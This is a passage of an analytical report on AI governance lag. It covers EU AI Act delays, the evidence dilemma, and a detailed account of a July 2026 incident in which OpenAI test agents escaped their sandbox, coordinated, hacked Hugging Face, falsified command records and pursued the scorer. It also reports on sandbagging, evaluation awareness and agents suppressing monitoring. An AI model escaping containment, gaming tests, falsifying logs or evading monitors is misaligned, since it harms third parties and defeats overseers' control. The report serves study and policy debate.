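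The effect of lobbying on the timetable is harder to see. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the question of whether to regulate the developers of general-purpose models "one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers should only have to follow codes of conduct. France had a promising company to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The dispute nearly prevented a deal, but the negotiators reached one within a month, so lobbying probably did more to soften the rules than to delay them. France and Germany later tried to raise the threshold, which also concerned who would have duties rather than when the duties would start.

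The Omnibus deliberately postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*), and it became law just over eight months later, days before those duties would have begun. The legislators had a reasonable argument, since a company that has to comply before the standards are published may spend a lot of money on the wrong thing. But the original Act let the Commission write temporary specifications if the standards were late, and these were not ready either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. If she is right, companies will face the same heavy duties in 2027, and job applicants and borrowers will go without the protection those duties offer until then.

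The same law shows that the EU can also add a rule quickly. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they produced and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added a ban on such systems to the Omnibus. It took effect about a year after the scandal began, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

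Vergnolle doubts that the missing rule was the main problem. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce such risks, yet none of the company's three annual reports mentioned Grok. A regulator that had read them could have asked about the omission before the scandal. A new ban will not help much either if regulators do not enforce it.

### Italy and China moved faster

Two governments acted on generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Neither waited for a new statute.

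On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante used the GDPR, which had applied since 2018. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

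OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after 29 days of suspension. By then it had published more information, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. These were real gains, but they dealt only with problems that data-protection law covers. The Garante could not have used the GDPR to make OpenAI test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

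The suspension also briefly disrupted programmers' work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They estimated that the output of those in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. They also found a rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, which may explain part of the recovery. A longer ban on a tool that companies depended on would presumably have done more damage.

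The order, which existing law let the Garante issue within days, was also only provisional. The Garante took 21 months to finish its investigation and decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft of new rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final version took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before the EU's duties for model developers took effect. The regulator could move quickly because it was issuing administrative measures rather than legislation, and it could build on its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

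The regulator worked quickly, and as a result its draft had an obvious fault. It required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. After a month of public comment, the regulator changed this to a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and development that companies did not offer to the public, and labelled the measures "interim". That label makes mistakes easier to correct, so Collingridge would probably have approved of it.

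The measures require companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not undermine state power. These rules gave the government early control over the output of public chatbots, but did much less about dangerous abilities in models that companies use internally. Chinese citizens also had little power to challenge the political restrictions. An elected parliament and independent courts slow legislation, but they also give people a way to resist such restrictions.

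These cases suggest that the lag depends heavily on the legal instrument. The Garante took four months to apply an existing law, China's regulator took eight and a half to issue new rules, and the EU took 32 to bring a new statute into effect for model developers. The Garante's order and China's interim measures were also narrower than the AI Act, so their speed does not show that the EU could have passed the Act in a few months.

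### Outrun by technology or slowed by choice?

On one reading, AI developed faster than the law. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter for the models that would soon matter most, and legislators then added one that relies on a training-computation threshold just as developers were finding another way to make models more capable. Another reading is that Europeans slowed the law down themselves. They gave companies long grace periods, let standards and national authorities fall behind schedule, left the threshold unchanged and then voted to postpone the high-risk duties.

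Technological change explains much of why the text fitted AI badly, while choices and administrative failures explain most of the delay. Passing the law faster would not have improved the fit and might have made it worse. The EU agreed on the Digital Services Act 16 months after its proposal. At that pace, it would have settled the AI Act in about August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, with at most a limited provision on general-purpose models. It could have amended the Act afterwards, as the Omnibus shows, but only if it had noticed the problem and wanted to fix it.

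The law has not always been behind. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators and coordination between companies on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had been EU law since August 2025. It was still a proposal in the United States, which relied mainly on voluntary measures.

"Slowed by choice" is clearly the better description of the high-risk duties, because at least 67 of the 79 months had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The case is more mixed for general-purpose models. Legislators agreed on the rules for them within about a year of ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a new chapter of a major law. But they then gave companies 20 months before anyone had to comply, and made the Commission wait another 12 before it could fine a company that didn't.

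## The evidence dilemma in the international scientific reports

When EU legislators chose a threshold for systemic risk in 2023, they had little evidence about which models would be dangerous. If they had waited for more, they might have had no rule when such models arrived. Scientists who advise governments on AI call this the "evidence dilemma". The term appears in three international reports, which turn a general complaint about pace into an argument that people can check.

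### Who wrote the reports

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI. The British government provided staff, but the writers controlled the content. After an interim version in May 2024, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was the first full review. It was written by 96 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. It had the same mandate but covered only risks at the frontier of AI, because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest.

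The UN General Assembly created its own panel in 2025, under resolution 79/325, whose members do not represent their governments. At the launch of the panel's preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained only what all the members agreed on. The report's disclaimer is slightly weaker, stating that there was broad consensus but that no member is expected to endorse every point.

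All three reports describe the dilemma without recommending a policy. Bengio said at the launch that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence.

That all three reports use the term is weak evidence that it is right, since Bengio chaired or co-chaired all of them and at least four other members of the UN panel had contributed to the 2025 edition. The term has still influenced policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the definition from the international report and builds on its review of the science.

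### The argument

The dilemma has four premises:

1. To make a good decision about a risk, policymakers need evidence of how serious it is and what would reduce it.
2. That evidence takes time to collect, and AI may change faster.
3. If policymakers act without it, their measures may be useless or harmful.
4. If they wait for it, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

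So policymakers can make a serious mistake whether they act or wait. In 2025 Bengio described early measures as possibly "ineffective or unnecessary", and the 2026 edition added that they could do harm or become entrenched. The United Nations panel's definition says that policymakers need evidence to make informed decisions, but that the evidence may come too late. It leaves out the risks of acting early, and without those risks there is little reason to hesitate. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Guterres accordingly told governments "do not wait".

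The evidence dilemma applies only to some risks. By January 2025 there was already good evidence that people used AI for scams and to make sexual images of others without their consent, and that models produced biased answers. The dilemma does not excuse a government that has failed to act on these harms. It fits AI-assisted biological attacks or a loss of control over AI much better, because some experts think such dangers are decades away and others expect them within a few years.

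The dilemma is also weaker when mistakes are easier to undo. China's regulator, for example, risked little by acting early, because it could drop its demand for true content before its rules took effect.

### Evidence that goes out of date

In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait at least learn something useful. For example, most of what planners learn from running one large power station will apply to the next. With AI, the evidence can go out of date while researchers are still collecting it.

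The first international report needed an update before it was published. The text was finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. Similarly, the UN panel's figures ran only to May 2026, and by July, Ressa said, that already felt "like a while ago".

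Evidence that AI has a dangerous ability tends to stay valid longer than evidence that it lacks one. If researchers show that a model can find a flaw in widely used software, its successors can probably do so too, because they are usually more capable. But a finding that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon holds only for that model. The 2025 report noted that one company had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium", and later that year several companies could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices. Evidence of bad behaviour can also go out of date if the developer corrects the fault in the next model.

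Governments therefore need fresh evidence for each generation of models, and waiting longer won't necessarily leave them better informed. The 2025 report describes two kinds of scheme that might help. Under the first, a developer or government decides in advance which safeguards it will introduce if evidence of a risk appears. Under the second, a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, the first allows its release and the second prevents it, but both need tests that people can trust.

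### Why AI is hard to test

Section 2.1 of the United Nations panel's report lists six problems with AI testing. The first is that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel says, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Governments could address this without new science by giving outside testers a legal right of access.

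Models can also memorise the answers to a test. If the questions and solutions are on the internet, they may end up in the training data, and the model may then get full marks without being able to solve similar problems. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but that makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the test.

Many tests have become too easy. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI. The best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. If scores kept rising at that rate, a model would answer every question correctly about two years later.

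A test stops being useful well before models reach a perfect score. Suppose one model makes half as many mistakes as another. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75%, and the difference is obvious. If the weaker model scores 96%, the stronger one scores 98%, a difference of four answers on a 200-question test, which could easily be chance. Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model should score only 97%. The best models already score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, which is close to this range.

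A very hard test has the opposite weakness, since it cannot distinguish between models that get almost everything wrong. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from near the bottom of the range to the middle in those 16 months, so the test may be at its most informative now. A test that has become too easy is still somewhat useful for safety. If a model gets full marks on questions about dangerous viruses, it probably has the knowledge they cover. But the score doesn't show how much more it knows, or whether the next model will be more dangerous.

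The panel's next two problems are worse together. One is deception, which it defines as an AI system systematically misleading people or other systems about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. In laboratory experiments, models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use, but the panel says people increasingly observe deception in practice.

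A model may also recognise when someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common since January 2025. Such a model could deliberately perform badly on a test for a dangerous ability, whether or not a person told it to. Researchers call this sandbagging and have seen it in experiments.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory conditions and reduced pollution only then. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Repeating a test on an AI model reduces the effect of chance, but it likewise does not correct a misleading result if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises the test.

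AI agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. An agent may use several tools and work for a long time without supervision, so a tester has to judge a series of actions and their effects. The panel considers the methods for this underdeveloped. Agents that interact may also conflict, fail to coordinate or collude, and testing each one alone would not reveal this.

### Three ways to improve the evidence

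The panel's first response is to replace fixed question sets with changing environments where a model must carry out a task. A tester might ask it to repair a working program and then run the program. The answers to such tests are harder to memorise, designers can raise the difficulty more easily, and the tasks are closer to the work that agents do. But these environments cost more to build than a quiz, and the panel says that few organisations have invested enough in them.

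The panel also recommends interpretability, which it takes to include reading a model's chain of thought as well as examining its internal workings. One method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on a model's activations to judge whether the model is being honest. This might reveal deception that isn't apparent from the model's answers. Outsiders can use this method on a company's private model only if the company gives them much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

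The remaining response is to keep measuring after release, by collecting anonymised data on how people use a model, reports of incidents and users' accounts of their experiences. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents. But there is no common standard for analysing usage without invading people's privacy, and developers cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded.

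The United Nations panel concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". Its proposals show that researchers could measure AI better than they do now, but not that measurement could catch up with capability. A government also cannot use measurements taken after a release to decide whether to allow it. Such measurements can shorten the time between a harm and the response, which is valuable if the harm starts small, as with a new type of scam, but much less valuable if the first incident could be a catastrophe.

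### Measuring and understanding are different

According to the heading of section 2.1, AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to "measure or govern" them. The United Nations press statement issued with the report quotes Bengio's claim that capabilities are outpacing "scientific understanding". His claim is broader, because understanding also includes explanation and prediction. For example, doctors can measure blood pressure accurately, but they cannot trace most patients' high blood pressure to a single cause.

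The difference matters most when someone wants to show that a model cannot do something. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. One lie in 100 tests is strong evidence that it can. If it never lies, researchers have the same problem that OpenAI had with its simulation of Astra. They need a reason to think that other situations are similar to the tests, and a good reason usually comes from understanding how the system works. An engineer can certify a bridge without driving every possible lorry across it, because she knows enough about steel to calculate how much weight the bridge will bear. The British government's AI Safety Institute acknowledged this limit when it said it would not designate any AI system as "safe".

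The panel's evidence in section 2.1 supports the narrower claim better. Memorised answers and overly easy tests are measurement failures, and they provide little evidence about whether scientists can explain how models work. Even for measurement, the panel's figures show how fast scores have risen but not how fast tests have improved. Humanity's Last Exam was itself an improvement, since its designers made it harder than earlier tests.

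A government that lacks good measurements of AI can pay for better tests and require companies to let independent experts run them. If it lacks a scientific explanation of how models work, it can fund research but cannot know when that research will produce one. The panel's optimism therefore seems more justified about measuring AI than about understanding it.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

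In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same month, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. In the meantime, it called for research on how much AI adds to the risk from what people can already do without it, and for a plan setting out in advance which policies would suit which conditions.

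Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever obtaining the evidence. They argued that what researchers know about AI is already skewed, because harms that are easy to measure get more attention and companies decide what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

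Casper and colleagues also pointed out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". But this is a poor precedent for the more speculative risks of AI, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Their example of the ozone layer is closer, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

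They also made the more personal criticism that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The article now includes a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues based their main proposal on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argued that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will produce some of the missing evidence.

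They listed 15 objectives for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine and partly met five, while Britain had met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI risks. The United States had met only that same one, though officials had proposed rules that would partly meet two others. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate more evidence.

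The strongest argument for these rules is that they make developers write down evidence they might otherwise leave unrecorded. Lawyers often warn companies against recording a danger in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence to disclose, even if it is honest about the documents it keeps. If the law requires every developer to write a risk assessment, a developer can no longer avoid trouble by leaving the danger out of its records.

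By July 2025 the two sides were closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as use it, and that disagreement among experts could prompt policymakers to speed up that work. Twenty scholars were behind the article, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Bommasani and Casper had both worked on the international report that made the term "evidence dilemma" familiar, and both later worked on the second edition.

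### The cost of acting too early

Rules that produce evidence avoid much of the dilemma, because governments can adopt them before they know how dangerous AI is. Casper and colleagues write that registering models above a computing threshold could create some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the risks. This seems right for a simple register. An independent assessment of every advanced model would cost more, though some large developers have already promised to assess their models.

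A required test can be as misleading as a voluntary one. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, a law that makes developers publish the results will give regulators a lot of unreliable evidence. It may also make the public overconfident. Regulators would need enough expert staff to notice that the results were unreliable.

These rules also do not settle what to do while the evidence is coming in. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing rules until people understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computer systems. This caution is reasonable because a bad rule can impose costs for years and protect nobody. But keeping the existing rules is also a decision made under uncertainty, and it can be wrong.

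Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and has a 2% chance each year of preventing $200 billion of damage. The expected saving is 0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth having, even though it will seem unnecessary in 98 years out of 100. A government that insisted on proof that the damage was coming would reject it.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to the 2%. They argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, because there are no past cases to learn from. If they are right, nobody can do this calculation for the most extreme risks, but nobody can show that the probability is close to zero either, so their objection does not favour waiting. Policymakers can still follow Collingridge's advice without a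 probability and choose the option whose mistakes would be easier to correct.

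## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Governments want companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but the tests themselves can do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two long reports describe the event almost day by day, so readers can use this one case to compare what the AI could do, what its developer understood and what institutions could govern.

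### From the first message to the disclosure

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI wanted to know the most its agents could do, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company did not intend to release drove most of what followed. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

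The main events were:

- 8 July: agents reach the internet and begin leaving messages for one another in a shared software service.
- 10 July: an agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and shares them.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face, run their own code on dozens of its servers and copy some private data and code.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
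- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects that activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its agents were involved.

The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

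### What the testers had not planned for

ExploitGym measures what one agent can do to one program, but these agents worked as a group. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with help from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

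The agents divided up the work, and some coordinated the rest, including one that sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the group. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. If so, OpenAI could not have measured this capability by testing agents one at a time. The UN panel described this weakness in AI testing the same month.

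METR often writes that the agents "believed" or "wanted" something, as shorthand for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought and what they did next. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then joined it. A few declined to join and left.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases METR found were small trials, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

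The agents misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

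### Who did it, and why

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. On the sixth day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Making this connection required good records and somebody to compare them, but no explanation of how a neural network works.

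The agents' motive took longer to establish. In July the companies thought the agents had been looking for answers to the test, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scorer worked. They hoped to see records of other ExploitGym runs. In its account of the same day, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but also described the agents' concern with the scorer.

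These explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could prevent a repeat by storing them more securely. That would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate. In that case, it would be more useful to remove impossible tasks, or to reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible.

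OpenAI's figures support the second approach. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI says it now trains models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

METR's conclusion about motive is probably right, since the agents described their aims in their reasoning and messages. But it is based on six days' work at OpenAI by three people, who had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule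 out that it had lied. The investigators also could not run the research model that had done most of the hacking.

METR also did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope. A full investigation that covered this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals. OpenAI searched its own training records for causes. It found that cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

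OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. It could test the explanation by training a similar model without those rewards and checking whether the behaviour disappeared.

### Which duties applied

OpenAI had few clear legal duties to prevent the intrusion or report it. The European Commission could not yet enforce the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, because its power to fine developers began 20 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control qualifies as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so the intrusion may not have qualified. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have covered part of the intrusion.

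The law on hacking was also uncertain. The main US statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Bennett Moses had described this kind of uncertainty about old rules. In September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in security tests hack somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

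A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference after 20 July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. Reports of what its staff had seen in May and June would have been more useful, but a rule covering only harmful incidents would not have required them.

### What the authorities did

By 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley had given OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties sent separate requests (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, a member of the coalition, wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding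 Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company had only used it internally.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. Marchant found the same weakness in most soft-law programmes for AI.

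The FTC had more power. Over the summer it had opened an inquiry that became public on 30 September (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems. According to CBS News, the agency wants documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

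California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety practices. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

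Both the FTC and California relied on general laws much older than these models, as Italy's data-protection authority had done with ChatGPT. But the penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, roughly the value of the credits METR's investigation used. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money.

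The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested this claim, and not all the incidents were successful attacks. If the numbers are right, officials learned about most of them only because they asked. That would be better evidence of a governance gap than the four months it took to sue, which is quick for a case of this kind.

### OpenAI slows down

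OpenAI's own response was faster. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, reports that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company wrote that the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

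A second pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got past network controls on the 20th and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October release, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised.

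These decisions are good evidence that people can change how fast AI advances. OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed its work several times in three months, at some cost, without a court order or a new law. But it decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and it acted only after something had gone wrong. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, about a ninth of four months, the faster of the doubling times the UN panel gives for the time horizon. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after restarting its largest training run.

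### A gap, or ordinary carelessness?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the intrusion raises the question of whether companies' safeguards can "keep pace with" their models, which is the gap claim applied to one company. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for the world and said that many other models would soon have similar abilities. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley used recent warnings about the existential risk of AI to support his inquiry.

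Bonta rejects this kind of account. He said that stories about the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies", but that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Security specialists came to a similar view in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Both sides have an interest in their own account, since OpenAI looks less careless if the whole industry has the problem, and Bonta has a stronger case if the company could have foreseen the attack.

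Some evidence in the reports supports the first reading. OpenAI had tested its closed environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking somebody without authorisation. The model's developer did not expect the agents to organise themselves this way, and investigators needed another AI model to work out what the agents had done.

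The second reading has more support, much of it from OpenAI's own timeline. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service in the same way. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

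OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. But some of its staff did know about it, so the problem was closer to the gap between understanding and governance, rather than a gap in scientific understanding. The company needed a rule about who must hear of an escape and who can stop a test more than it needed a better explanation of its models.

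OpenAI also had protections that it did not use in these tests. One was chain-of-thought monitoring, which it already used for many of its models. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system after the incident with the agents' behaviour in mind. In a separate experiment, it found that agents' tendency to attack outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Some of this protection would have defeated the purpose of the tests, which was to measure what agents could do without safeguards, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents without limiting what they did.

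Known practice could therefore probably have prevented the July intrusion, or at least shortened it. But the gap reading explains why an ordinary mistake had such unusual consequences. A company that leaves a weak point in a network used by a few researchers may go years without a problem. Thousands of agents that work day and night and share what they find are much more likely to discover it. OpenAI similarly says in its technical report that groups of agents do not change the basic rules of security but do require stricter defences.

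The same practices may also work less well on later models. The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor reading their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. According to California's complaint, the company also reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The complaint alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in.

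## Calls to slow AI down or speed government up, 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face intrusion were one company's decision. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and eventually AI companies have called for broader action. Some want every leading developer to slow down, some want governments to speed up, and many want both. Nearly all of them believe AI is advancing faster than people can understand or govern it, so that belief alone is not enough to decide which remedy is right.

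### Tegmark's wisdom race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He has long described the future as a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that people could learn from their mistakes with weaker technologies, as when they invented the fire extinguisher after burning down houses. But one mistake with nuclear weapons or very advanced AI, in his view, might do too much damage for anybody to learn from it.

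Tegmark's image of a race uses "wisdom" for both understanding and governance, and it leaves open how to win. At first, he wrote on the institute's website that it thought the best way to win was to support safety research rather than hold the technology back. In 2015 the institute began giving researchers grants from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. In 2023 it called for AI development to slow down.

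### The 2023 pause letter

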